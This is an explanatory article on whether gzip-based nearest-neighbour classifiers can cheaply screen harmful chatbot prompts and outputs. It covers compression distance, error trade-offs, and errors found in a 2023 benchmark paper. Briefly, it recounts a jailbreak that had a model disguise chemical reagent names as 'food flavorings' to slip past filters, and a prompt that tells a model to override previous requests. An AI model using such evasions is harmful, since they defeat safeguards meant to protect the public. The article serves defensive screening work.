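# Compression-based nearest-neighbour classifiers as cheap screens for harmful text

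## Screening text for policy violations, and the case for doing it with a file compressor

A compression-based nearest-neighbour classifier sorts texts with an ordinary file compressor, the kind of program that makes zip files. It measures how much each text in a human-labelled collection helps the compressor shorten a new text, then gives the new text the label of those that help most. *“Low-Resource” Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that a classifier built on gzip could compete with some neural networks at sorting documents by topic, with no training and no graphics processor (GPU).

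Companies that run AI chatbots need a cheap way to find the requests and answers that break their rules in a very large flow of text. It is still unclear whether the compressor method could help with part of this work. There are few direct tests on harmful text, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as topic sorting and spam filtering.

### What a screen does

A screen is a first check that takes little computing and is used to decide which texts get a closer look and which ones the operator (whoever runs the AI system) blocks at once. It can check prompts before they reach the model, or outputs before they reach the user. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of such defences, that checking prompts saves computing because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. The advantage of checking outputs is that they are the text that could do the harm. Sometimes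 neither check is enough alone. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a case from Anthropic's testing of its Claude models in which attackers had the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so the answer looked innocent unless it was read alongside the prompt.

A flag can lead to several responses, not just a refusal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists extra instructions that steer the model's answer, a complete stop in a narrow set of cases, and warnings or termination for accounts with a pattern of violations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

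Policy-violating text is any request or output that the operator's written rules forbid, whatever its topic. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for a screening service from Amazon's cloud division, lists categories for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attacks on the model itself. Other rules are specific to one site. A video-game forum, for example, may want to catch posts about cheating in the game. A rule can also allow some requests about a subject and forbid others. Anthropic wants Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the treaty on chemical weapons.

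### Word lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest screen is a list of forbidden words. In Amazon's version, described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer enters up to 10,000 items, each a word or a phrase of at most three words, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts and outputs. Such a list takes very little compute to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But it misses a forbidden word with one letter changed, and it flags innocent text that happens to contain a listed phrase. Datta and Rajasekar (2025), in *JavelinGuard*, discuss a prompt in which a user asks for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment and ends by telling the model to override all previous requests. That wording is typical of attempts to get a model to break its rules, and a public test set labels the prompt as an attack, which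 Datta and Rajasekar consider a mistake.

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set, for example "violating" or "acceptable". To build one, developers usually collect texts, have people label them, and divide them into two sets. They use the training set to adjust the program's internal numbers, and hold back the test set to measure how well the program labels new texts. AG News, a collection of short news items often used in this research, has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four topics. A test means little if the same texts appear in both sets, so Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked for overlap when they split 43,523 prompts into training, tuning and test sets for *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*.

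A bag-of-words classifier looks at which words occur in a text, and how often, but ignores their order. To make a fine-tuned classifier, a developer takes a language model already pretrained on a huge body of general text and trains it further on labelled examples of the task. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the usual point of comparison. Its base version has about 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was pretrained on billions of words and word fragments. A guard model is a fine-tuned classifier built to judge whether the prompts or outputs of an AI system break a policy.

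Examples convey rules indirectly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional safety classifier curate thousands of safe and unsafe texts, and that the policy itself is never part of the classifier's input. The classifier has to learn the rules from whatever the unsafe texts have in common, so the developers must retrain it if the policy changes.

Using a large language model as a judge avoids this. The operator gives the model the written policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict, often with its reasoning, so the operator can change the screen just by editing the policy. The drawback is the computing it requires. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. It limits this by using small classifiers to select which texts the large model examines, an arrangement called a cascade. OpenAI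 has also observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that works directly from the policy.

### Counting the errors

A screen can miss a violating text or flag an acceptable one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each error occurs. Recall is the share of violating texts that the screen catches, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a text counts as violating. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false positive rate.

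Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this trade-off on a small chatbot. They sent it 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, first with no filter and then with a decision model called Jev filtering the prompts. The share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A more lenient setup, which also checked the output for about 8% of all prompts, let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones.

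Large operators aim for far fewer false alarms than that. Anthropic's first classifiers of this type raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. Their successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic and added roughly 1% to computation.

About three in four of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's prompts were harmful, a much higher share than in ordinary use. The base rate is the share of all traffic that violates policy. ToxicChat, a collection of queries that people sent to an open-source chatbot, gives some idea of how low it can be. Datta and Rajasekar count 204 jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) among 10,165 entries, or 2%. At that base rate, the false positive rate applies to 98 of every 100 texts and recall to only two.

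### Why an operator might want to do without a GPU or training

Money is the obvious reason. Majhi and colleagues found that their two fine-tuned transformers cost 45 and 80 times as much per request as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which they ran on word frequencies. They also put the delay from a GPU classifier at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request, which people notice in a conversation. These costs are hardest on small platforms. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools for platforms without access to the moderation products that large companies use. Anthropic's very cheap first stage probably doesn't help most of these platforms, because it reuses the internal computations of the model it guards, and a business that rents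 a model over the internet normally can't access those.

Some screens also have to run on the device itself. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, gives the example of a robot and proposes a fine-tuned model with 395 million parameters. It needs about a hundredth of the computation of a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Datta and Rajasekar built classifiers of similar size that run quickly on standard processors, so a fine-tuned model does not always need a GPU once it is in use. It does need training, though, which took one to four hours on a data-centre GPU for each of Datta and Rajasekar's models.

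Training needs labelled examples too, and an operator who meets a new form of abuse may have only a dozen when a traditional classifier needs thousands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which chatbots did harmful things more often in languages that their training data barely covered, including many languages of the Global South. A classifier fine-tuned from a pretrained model may well inherit the same weakness. gzip has no pretraining and works on bytes, whatever the language, and Jiang and colleagues tested it on news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

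### Nearest neighbours, with gzip measuring the distance

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier is one of the simplest classifiers. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes two steps, which are to find the k stored examples closest to the new text and then give the text the most common label among them. With k set to 3, a text with two violating neighbours and one acceptable neighbour is labelled as violating. There is no training stage. The program keeps its labelled examples, called the reference set, in memory and does all its computation when a text comes in. An operator who discovers a new kind of violation can add an example to the reference set, and every later text will be compared with it.

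The compressor is used to measure which texts are closest. gzip shortens a file by finding stretches of characters that have occurred earlier in it. If two texts share many such stretches, the two joined together compress to little more than the size of one compressed alone. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a news line about a Japanese company's flying microrobot. After that line, a compressor needs fewer extra bytes for a line about a tiny flying robot in Japan than for one about a swimmer's gold medal. The normalised compression distance (NCD) expresses the saving as a number, near 0 for copies and near 1 for unrelated texts.

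A kNN classifier that uses NCD with gzip as the compressor is called gzip-kNN. The whole program fits in 14 lines of Python. It can also be fast when the reference set is tiny. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that NCD classification of AG News took just under a millisecond per item on an Apple M1 Max chip, with one stored example per topic.

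### The case in six premises

The argument for using gzip-kNN as a screen needs six premises. They are separate claims, and evidence for one seldom settles another.

1. Compressed length measures a useful similarity. The bytes that gzip saves on a pair of texts have to track a likeness that matters to the decision, and not just shared formatting or stock phrases. The theoretical backing comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. No algorithm can compute that length in general, so a real compressor stands in for it.

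2. A classifier built on this similarity matches fine-tuned models. Jiang and colleagues reported results of this kind against BERT. An operator with a better classifier waiting behind the screen could settle for a weaker version of the premise, as long as the screen's recall stayed high.

3. What holds for topics holds for violations. The 2023 experiments were about topics, and Jiang and colleagues encouraged people to keep real-world use of the method to topic classification. A screen has to separate texts that may share a topic and much of their vocabulary, like the chemistry homework and the request for a forbidden synthesis.

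4. It costs less than alternatives that do as well. The rivals include bag-of-words classifiers and small fine-tuned models on ordinary processors, as well as large models on GPUs. On the other side of the ledger, gzip-kNN compares every new text with every example in the reference set, and somebody has to collect and label those examples.

5. Its errors are tolerable when violations are rare. How many false alarms an operator can bear depends on what a flag sets off. A refusal costs a legitimate user an answer, whereas a second check costs only some computing and a short delay.

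6. It holds when authors change their wording. People whose requests a screen blocks will try again with other words or spellings, or in another language, and the forbidden category itself may look different a year later, which researchers call concept drift. Since gzip matches literal runs of characters, enough of the old wording has to survive in the new text for the reference set to be of use.

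## How compressed length becomes a measure of similarity

The first of the six premises is that the bytes gzip saves by compressing two texts together reflect a similarity that matters for the decision. How far this holds depends on which similarities gzip can detect, so it helps to look at how it processes a text.

### What gzip does to a text

gzip works in two stages, which Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, set out for programmers. The first is LZ77, a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977. The program reads the text from left to right. Whenever the next three or more characters have occurred before, it can replace them with a back-reference, a pair of numbers giving how far back the earlier copy starts and how many characters to take from it. A back-reference covers 3 to 258 characters and reaches back at most 32,768 bytes,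 or 32 KB. That reach is gzip's window. Characters with no earlier match stay as they are.

The second stage, Huffman coding, gives frequent symbols short bit patterns and rare symbols long ones. In Deutsch's example, the symbols A, B, C and D have the codes 10, 0, 110 and 111, so a B takes one bit and a D takes three. gzip can build a code to suit each text, but it then has to store that code in the output, which usually takes more space than it saves when the text is short. It can instead use a built-in table, where an ordinary letter takes eight bits, as it did before compression. With this table, a back-reference to ten characters that occurred 50 places earlier takes 16 bits instead of 80. A back-reference to three characters at the far end of the window would take 25 bits instead of 24.

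Gzip wraps the compressed data in a header of at least 10 bytes and an 8-byte trailer, which holds a checksum and the original length (Deutsch, 1996, *GZIP file format specification version 4.3*). Every gzip file therefore carries at least 18 bytes that don't depend on how well the text compressed.

When text y follows text x in the same input, gzip can replace strings in y with references to matching strings in x. Let C(x) be the compressed length of x in bytes, and C(xy) that of the two texts joined. Then y adds C(xy) − C(x) bytes when it follows x, and C(y) minus this amount is the number of bytes saved by compressing the texts together.

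The three news sentences from Jiang and colleagues, about the microrobot and the gold medal, are short enough to check by hand. The first is "Japan's Seiko Epson Corp. has developed a 12-gram flying microrobot." The second, about a "tiny flying robot" that "has been unveiled in Japan", has five runs of three or more characters in common with it:

- "flying", with the spaces on both sides
- "robot", from the end of "microrobot"
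- "has", with its spaces
- "Japan"
- "ed" and a space, from "developed" and "unveiled"

The third sentence, the one about the medal, shares only "on" and a space, from "Epson" and "won".

If the second sentence follows the first, the compressor encodes "flying" and the spaces around it in 16 bits instead of 64. "Robot" saves 25 bits and "has" saves 23, so a word that could appear in any news story reduces the compressed length almost as much as the word that names the subject. "12-gram" doesn't reduce the bits needed for "tiny", although both describe the machine's size.

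*gzip+kNN*, a later blog post by the paper's first author, gives measured lengths for a nearly identical trio of sentences, with "US" in place of Japan and comic-book names for the company and the swimmer. The second and third sentences each compress to 72 bytes alone. The first sentence compresses to 122 bytes when joined with the robot sentence, which is on the same topic, and to 130 bytes when joined with the medal sentence, which is on a different one. "US" contributes nothing to this eight-byte difference because two letters are too few for a back-reference.

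### From shortest programs to a formula

Eight bytes is a much larger saving for a sentence than for a book, so the saving has to be measured relative to the length of the text. The formula for this comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y as input.

This conditional complexity is lopsided. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, give the example of the *Mona Lisa* and a blank canvas: a very short program can wipe the painting, but to paint it on the canvas a program has to contain a full description of it. Information distance takes the larger of the two lengths:

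E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

Up to a small error, this distance is also the length of the shortest single program that converts each object into the other. An image and its negative are very close together because the short program "invert every pixel" converts either one into the other.

If some procedure can approximate a distance D from above, and D doesn't place too many objects close to any one object, then E(x, y) is at most D(x, y) plus a constant. This theorem makes E appealing, because it means E will be small whenever two objects are alike in any respect that such a distance can detect.

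E still needs to be scaled for length, as Vitányi and colleagues show with two related bacteria, *E. coli*, with a genome of about 4.8 million bases, and *H. influenzae*, with 1.8 million. The difference in length dominates the distance between them, so *H. influenzae* is closer under E to a distantly related species with a genome of 2.18 million bases. Dividing E by max{K(x), K(y)} corrects this and gives the normalised information distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

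Two steps lead from there to something a computer can run. Up to a small error, K(y|x) equals K(xy) − K(x), so the larger of the two conditional complexities becomes K(xy) − min{K(x), K(y)}. Then the compressed length C takes the place of K. With m for the smaller of C(x) and C(y), and M for the larger, the result is:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − m) / M

Hurwitz and colleagues illustrate the formula with the strings x = ababa, y = babab and z = abcefg, which compress to 4, 4 and 5 bytes in their example. When joined, x and y compress to 5 bytes, since y mostly repeats what is in x, while x and z compress to 8 bytes. So NCD(x, y) = (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25, and NCD(x, z) = (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

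NCD also equals 1 − s/max(C(x), C(y)), where s = C(x) + C(y) − C(xy) is the number of bytes saved by compressing x and y together. In the example the savings are 3 bytes out of 4 and 1 byte out of 5. Several variants exist, and most differ only in the divisor. The compression-based dissimilarity measure divides the saving by C(x) + C(y), and compression-based cosine divides it by the square root of C(x)C(y). Hurwitz and colleagues think this common form helps explain why the variants perform so similarly in experiments.

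Most of the theory's guarantees no longer hold when C replaces K. The shortest program can exploit any regularity that a program can express, but gzip can exploit only exact repeats within 32 KB and uneven letter frequencies. If someone shifts every letter of a page one place along the alphabet, a very short program can undo the change, so the ideal distance is tiny. gzip, however, finds almost no strings in common, and the NCD is near 1. The size of the error is also unknown. A compressed length can only overestimate K(x), but NCD subtracts one overestimate from another, so it may be too high or too low.

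Even the ideal distance would miss much of the meaning in short texts. In K(x|y), the program receives the other text but no knowledge of English. To get from "robot" to "automaton", it would have to include a thesaurus entry, which is longer than spelling out "automaton".

### Two ways to classify with it

Given NCD, the gzip-kNN classifier is a short procedure:

1. Compress every text y in the reference set once, and store C(y).
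2. When a new text x arrives, compress it to get C(x).
3. For each reference text y, join x and y with a space, compress the result and compute NCD(x, y).
4. Give x the most common label among the k reference texts with the lowest NCD.

Step 3 takes up most of the running time because it runs once for every reference text. Jiang and colleagues set k to 2 throughout, which leaves a tie when the two neighbours have different labels. Sinai (2023) notes in *gzip knn*, a reimplementation of the method, that an odd k of at least 3 rules out ties when there are only two labels, as in a simple screen.

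The older alternative is a per-class compression model. The operator joins all the examples of a class into one long text B and records C(B). To classify a new text x, the program appends it to each class's text and picks the class with the smallest C(Bx) − C(B), which is the compressed length that x adds to that class's text. A screen with two classes therefore needs only two compressions per new text, however many examples it holds, although each compression processes a much longer text. Some compressors, such as zstandard, can build a dictionary from each class in advance, so that the program compresses only x.

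An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so the class that gives a text its shortest code is the one whose model makes the text most probable. This approach is closely related to normalised compression distance (NCD). Hurwitz and colleagues prove that if all reference pieces have the same compressed length, the piece with the lowest NCD also has the lowest C(Bx) − C(B), the increase in compressed length when text x is appended to piece B.

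Jiang and colleagues compared kNN with per-class models, using gzip and 100 examples per class. kNN did slightly better on AG News (75.2% against 73.9%) and much better on SogouNews, a set of long Chinese news items in Latin letters (86.2% against 74.1%). The per-class models did better on DBpedia's encyclopedia entries (88.0% against 85.2%) and on questions from Yahoo Answers (40.8% against 35.2%).

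The window explains the SogouNews result, because the text for one class ran to more than 1,000 KB and gzip could refer back only to the last 32 KB. It probably also explains why the per-class version reached no more than 74.5% with the full AG News training set. An AG News item averages 236 characters, so the window holds about 140 of them, and the other 29,000 or so in each class have no effect. This is a fault of gzip more than of per-class models. Hurwitz and colleagues tried several compressors, and their best per-class configuration reached 90.6% on the full set.

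### Short texts, long texts and broken axioms

English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3 under DEFLATE, according to Deutsch, but a single sentence can grow. Gzip turns the blog post's 53-character robot sentence into 72 bytes.

Part of the trouble comes from the wrapper's 18 fixed bytes, which cancel out of the top of the NCD formula but stay in the bottom. Adding them to each length in the ababa example changes 0.25 to 1/22, or 0.05, and 0.80 to 4/23, or 0.17. Two completely unrelated texts would get an NCD of 0.53 if their contents compressed to 20 bytes each, but 0.92 if they compressed to 200 bytes each. An operator can easily subtract the 18 bytes from each compressed length.

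The coarseness of measuring length in whole bytes is harder to fix. Sinai computed the distance from every AG News test item to all 120,000 training items and found that, on average, only 2.4% of an item's distances were distinct, which is fewer than 3,000 values. When several reference texts tie for the last of the k places, the program's sort order can decide the label. The problem gets worse as texts get shorter, and a request to a chatbot may be shorter than a news item.

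x and y should also be short enough to fit together within gzip's window. If a text of 33,000 characters follows an exact copy of itself, each character is slightly too far from its match, so gzip treats the second copy as new material. The NCD is then close to 1 when it should be close to 0. Few prompts are that long, but a pasted document or a long conversation can be. Vitányi and colleagues put the usable length at 450 KB for the compressor bzip2 and found no limit for the compressor PPMZ.

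Unequal lengths can distort the NCD even when both texts fit easily within the compressor's window. Suppose a reference text compresses to 100 bytes, and a new text that compresses to 1,000 bytes contains all of it word for word. The NCD is about (1,000 − 100)/1,000, or 0.90. A harmless reference text that also compresses to 1,000 bytes, but shares only enough stock phrases with the new text to save 150 bytes when the two are compressed together, gets 0.85, so it counts as the nearer neighbour. The same problem would arise with a forbidden request inside a long, otherwise innocent prompt. Per-class models don't divide by length, so they avoid this particular distortion.

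NCD may also fail to be a metric in the mathematical sense. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical objects, is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is never longer by the direct route than by a detour through a third object. Vitányi and colleagues list conditions on the compressor that make NCD a metric, apart from an error that shrinks as the texts get longer. Among these conditions, two copies of a text joined together should compress to the same length as one copy, and the order in which two texts are joined should not affect their compressed length. In informal tests, gzip met the conditions less well than bzip2 and PPMZ.

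Meyers, MacSween and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny, Hardware-Independent, Compression-based Classification*, found counter-examples to all four requirements. With gzip, the NCD between the letter A and itself is 0.05, because one A compresses to 21 bytes and two As to 22. The NCD between AAAA and itself is −0.04, because eight As compress to one byte less than four As do. NCD(AA, BAA) is 0.13 but NCD(BAA, AA) is 0.04, because BAA followed by AA puts four As in a row, a repeat that gzip can shorten. The distance from AAA to A is also greater than the sum of the distances from AAA to AAAA and from AAAA to A.

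These strings have four letters at most, and the discrepancies come to a byte or two, so the examples mainly add to the evidence about short texts. Plain kNN only sorts distances and doesn't rely on the triangle inequality. Asymmetry matters more, because the order in which two texts are joined can change which neighbour comes first. Meyers and colleagues suggest returning 0 for identical texts, and either sorting each pair alphabetically before joining it or averaging the distances from the two orders. They also report that NCD classifies as well as other string distances, and sometimes better, despite not being a true metric.

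### Better compressors, not always better neighbours

If gzip is a poor substitute for the shortest program, a stronger compressor should find better neighbours. Jiang and colleagues found some support for this. Across four ordinary compressors, accuracy rose with the compression ratio, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.72 depending on the number of examples. The exception was bz2, which compressed AG News to 2.57 bits per character, against 3.38 for gzip, but was the least accurate of the four on both AG News and DBpedia. Jiang and colleagues suspect that bz2 loses useful information when it rearranges the characters before compressing them.

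Language models make a much harder test possible. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and an arithmetic coder can use those probabilities to compress text. A word with probability one half takes about one bit, and a word with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) applied this method with RWKV, a model with 169 million parameters, and computed NCD from the compressed lengths. Excluding the size of the model itself, RWKV compressed AG News items to 24.8% of their original size, compared with 78.5% for gzip.

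Better compression did not reliably improve classification. With 5 to 100 examples per class, RWKV was more accurate than gzip on AG News, about level on a set of newsgroup posts, and less accurate on DBpedia, although it compressed DBpedia exactly as well as AG News. Two other language models of similar size, GPT-2 and OPT, also beat gzip on AG News and lost to it on DBpedia. LZMA, an ordinary compressor, made AG News items 7% longer and still classified about as well as gzip. Each trial used only 100 test texts, so small gaps mean little, but if compression determined accuracy, a compressor three times as good should have had a clear advantage on every dataset.

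The three researchers published a follow-up in 2025 with the subtitle "Better compression yet worse accuracy". In their 2026 survey, Hurwitz and colleagues say the likely reason is that joining two unrelated texts makes a sequence unlike anything in a language model's training data, so the model predicts it less accurately. It may also matter that the model already predicts ordinary English well, so the neighbouring text helps less. Using a higher compression level in the same program does seem to help a little. Raising zstandard from level 3 to level 15 improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations, by 1.6 percentage points on average.

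A language model can also compare texts using embeddings instead of compressed lengths. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. In the 2024 tests, embeddings gave far better neighbours than compressed lengths for OPT, but worse ones for GPT-2.

### Spelling and meaning

An experiment that Vitányi and colleagues describe, designed to compare languages, also shows the difference between similar wording and similar meaning. It used gzip to compute the NCD between every pair of translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 16 languages, and a program to build a family tree from the results. The tree separated the European, African and American languages, with a few oddities, whereas a measure of meaning would have grouped all 16 texts together because they mean the same thing. The tree placed English among the Romance languages because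 so much English vocabulary comes from French and Latin.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary compressors capture only "orthographic similarity", or likeness of spelling, and may not be enough for harder tasks such as recognising emotions. Hurwitz and colleagues describe compressors in gzip's family as automatically extracting character strings of varying length. This makes gzip-kNN similar to a bag-of-words classifier, but with strings in place of words.

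For a screen, the first premise holds to the extent that violating texts reuse the same strings, such as product names, set phrases or whole templates. Two differently worded requests for the same forbidden thing can have an NCD as high as that of two unrelated texts. A homework question and a request for a forbidden synthesis will have a lower NCD if they name the same chemicals.

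## Does gzip match a fine-tuned transformer?

The second premise is that a classifier built on compression distance can match a fine-tuned model. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from the 2023 paper by Jiang and colleagues, who compared gzip-kNN with BERT, a transformer (the type of neural network behind almost all current language models). Within weeks, readers who checked the code found that the paper's scores for gzip-kNN were too high, and the corrected scores are much less favourable.

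### The 2023 experiments

Jiang and colleagues used twelve datasets, seven of them standard English collections. AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers are large, with 120,000 to 1.4 million training texts. The other four have between 3,400 and 11,000. They are posts from 20 newsgroups (20News), medical abstracts on 23 cardiovascular diseases (Ohsumed), and two selections of Reuters news, one with 8 topics (R8) and one with 52 (R52).

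They chose the remaining five datasets because BERT's pretraining had not included such text. Three were news collections in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili. The fourth held Filipino texts of about ten words each from a project to monitor dengue fever, and the fifth was SogouNews, the Chinese news in Latin letters.

The simplest trained baseline was a bag-of-words classifier that used logistic regression to learn a weight for each word and topic. Its word counts were scaled with TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. The researchers also trained eight neural networks from scratch on each dataset and fine-tuned a pretrained BERT on each. They tested three other kNN classifiers, one of which compared texts only by length. It scored 27.5% on AG News, where guessing among four topics gives 25%, so gzip was not just detecting differences in length. The researchers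 tuned the neural networks' settings on the test data, which if anything raised the networks' scores relative to gzip's.

On AG News, gzip-kNN scored 93.7% and BERT 94.4%. The gap was much wider on 20News (68.5% against 86.8%) and Yahoo Answers (63.8% against 76.8%). These are three of seven datasets, and Jiang and colleagues claimed only that gzip was competitive with networks that had no pretraining on six of the seven. They made a stronger claim about five unfamiliar datasets, where gzip beat BERT and every other method they tried. On Kinyarwanda, for example, gzip scored 89.1% and BERT 83.8%.

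The paper also reports tests with five labelled examples per topic (five-shot tests). On the unfamiliar datasets, gzip scored far higher than BERT, with 45.8% against 24.0% on Kinyarwanda and 64.9% against 22.1% on SogouNews. On English text BERT was far ahead, with 80.3% against 58.7% on AG News and 96.4% against 62.2% on DBpedia, which comes from Wikipedia, part of BERT's pretraining data. So even before any correction, the paper did not show gzip beating BERT at sorting English text.

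### Two neighbours and a tie

Most of the trouble came from setting k = 2, a problem Ken Schutte raised in July 2023 in the blog post *Bad numbers in the “gzip beats BERT” paper?*. If the two nearest reference texts have the same label, the classifier gives the same answer as it would with one neighbour. If their labels differ, a common tie-break is to take the label of the closer text, which is also the one-neighbour answer, so the second neighbour adds nothing.

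The scoring code treated ties differently, counting an answer as right if either of the two tied labels was correct. No classifier could break ties this way in real use, because the correct label isn't available.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of test texts for which both neighbours have the right label, and t the share for which exactly one does. Then:

- Optimistic accuracy, with every such tie counted as right: O = a + t
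- Pessimistic accuracy, with every such tie counted as wrong: P = a
- Expected accuracy if a coin toss breaks the ties: R = a + t/2 = (O + P)/2

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, derived this average and called it the realistic score. Schutte rewrote the program as *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn* and scored it both ways. On AG News, the optimistic score is 93.7%, exactly as in the paper, and the coin-toss score is 86.3%. The pessimistic score must then be 78.9%. The 14.8-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic scores comes from ties in which one neighbour is right, about 1,100 of the 7,600 test items. Using only the nearest neighbour gives 87.6%, so the closer text was right in roughly three out of five of these ties.

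The table compares Schutte's one-neighbour scores with those of Jiang and colleagues, which are in the other three columns. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | gzip, as published | gzip, one neighbour | Logistic regression | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| DBpedia | 97.0 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Yahoo Answers | 63.8 | 48.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 |
| 20News | 68.5 | 60.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 |
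| Ohsumed | 52.1 | 36.5 | 54.9 | 74.1 |
| R8 | 95.4 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 98.2 |
| R52 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 96.0 |

In the published results, gzip beat logistic regression on AG News, R8 and R52, but with one neighbour it doesn't beat logistic regression on any of the seven datasets. The drop is largest on Yahoo Answers and Ohsumed. Ties don't explain all of the drop on those two, because Schutte's program got 62.2% and 48.1% even with the original scoring, a little below the published figures.

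Using more than one neighbour works better, at least with a large reference set. Schutte also tried higher values of k on AG News, and accuracy rose to 89.8% at k = 35, the same as logistic regression. This is still about 10 errors per 100 items, compared with between 5 and 6 for BERT.

For a screen with only two labels, the original scoring would inflate accuracy even more, because every tie between "violating" and "acceptable" includes the correct label. An operator could legitimately use two neighbours by flagging a text whenever either is violating. Recall would then equal the optimistic score on violating texts, but acceptable texts would get the pessimistic score, since a single violating neighbour is enough to flag them.

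### Test texts that were already in the reference set

The Filipino result, 99.8% for gzip, has a different fault. Jiang and colleagues list 500 test texts for this dataset, but when Schutte loaded it with their code, the test set contained the same 4,015 texts as the training set. Opitz attributes this to a data-loading error. Such an error helps a nearest-neighbour classifier more than most other classifiers, because each test text has a copy in the training set with the correct label and a distance close to zero.

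The almost perfect score should have looked suspicious anyway, because some of the Filipino texts had several labels and the researchers picked one at random. It would be hard for any classifier to predict those random picks so accurately for new texts.

Schutte found overlap in two of the African news collections as well. In Kirundi, 631 of the 698 distinct test texts (90.4%) also occur in the training set, and in Kinyarwanda 643 of 2,702 do (23.8%). Half of the Kirundi training set is duplicates, with 1,791 distinct texts out of 3,689. The overlap in Swahili is 0.5%, and the large English datasets have none.

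All the classifiers used the same data, so the overlap doesn't favour gzip alone, but it makes the Kirundi score nearly useless as evidence about new text. Gzip with one neighbour reached only 85.8% on Kirundi even though most of the test texts were in its reference set, probably because some identical texts have different labels.

### The first author's reply

Zhiying Jiang, the paper's first author, answered the criticism months later in the blog post *gzip+kNN*. Jiang wanted a single k for all the experiments, including those with five examples per class. A rule of thumb sets k to the square root of the number of training examples, which is about 2 for five examples. Jiang agrees that an even number was not a great choice.

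Jiang denies that the scoring was a bug. The original code could break ties at random, but that makes scores unstable. The team had already run 85 few-shot experiments, and repeating each one five times would have meant 425. They instead reported an upper bound, which is the score for a classifier that always guesses right in a tie. An appendix to the paper mentions "maximum possible accuracy", and the team scored the two kNN classifiers based on word and sentence embeddings the same way.

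Jiang also rejects the description of this score as "top-2 accuracy", which counts an answer as right when the correct label is among a model's two best guesses. If k is 3, the neighbours' labels are tech, tech and sports, and the correct label is sports, the code would count the answer as wrong because tech has the majority, whereas a top-3 score would count it as right. At k = 2 the two calculations happen to give the same number.

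The point about instability is weaker than it looks, because (O + P)/2 gives the exact coin-toss average from a single set of distances, without repeated runs, and taking the closer neighbour involves no randomness. Jiang concedes the main point, that it was unfair to compare gzip's upper bound with the ordinary scores of BERT and the other networks, and a mistake to leave out the random and minimum scores.

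The reply adds results with random tie-breaking. On the full datasets, gzip comes first only on SogouNews. Jiang calls it competitive on Kinyarwanda and Swahili, and bad on Kirundi and on a corrected version of the Filipino data. With five examples per class, gzip still beats every other method on four of the five unfamiliar datasets. On the fifth, Swahili, it loses to multilingual BERT, which was pretrained on 104 languages, including Swahili.

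Which method ranks first on SogouNews may depend on details of the run. Schutte got 95.1% with one neighbour, below the 95.7% of the best neural network in the original paper.

Jiang reasonably complains that people judge fairness inconsistently. Some critics objected that BERT had no pretraining in the African languages, but hardly anyone objects that BERT was pretrained on billions of words while gzip had no pretraining at all. This matters less for an operator than for a scientific comparison, since the operator can download the pretrained BERT for free.

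In the post, Jiang calls gzip-kNN "overhyped" but recommends it when labelled examples are few and nothing is known about the data in advance, or when the texts compress very well. Jiang and colleagues had found that gzip ranked higher against other methods on datasets that compress to fewer bits per character, with a rank correlation of 0.785 over eight datasets. They calculated those ranks from the optimistic scores, so the exact figure is doubtful.

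### Counting words instead

BERT was perhaps the wrong rival to worry about. Opitz asked whether gzip does anything that plain word-matching doesn't, and tested two bag-of-words methods.

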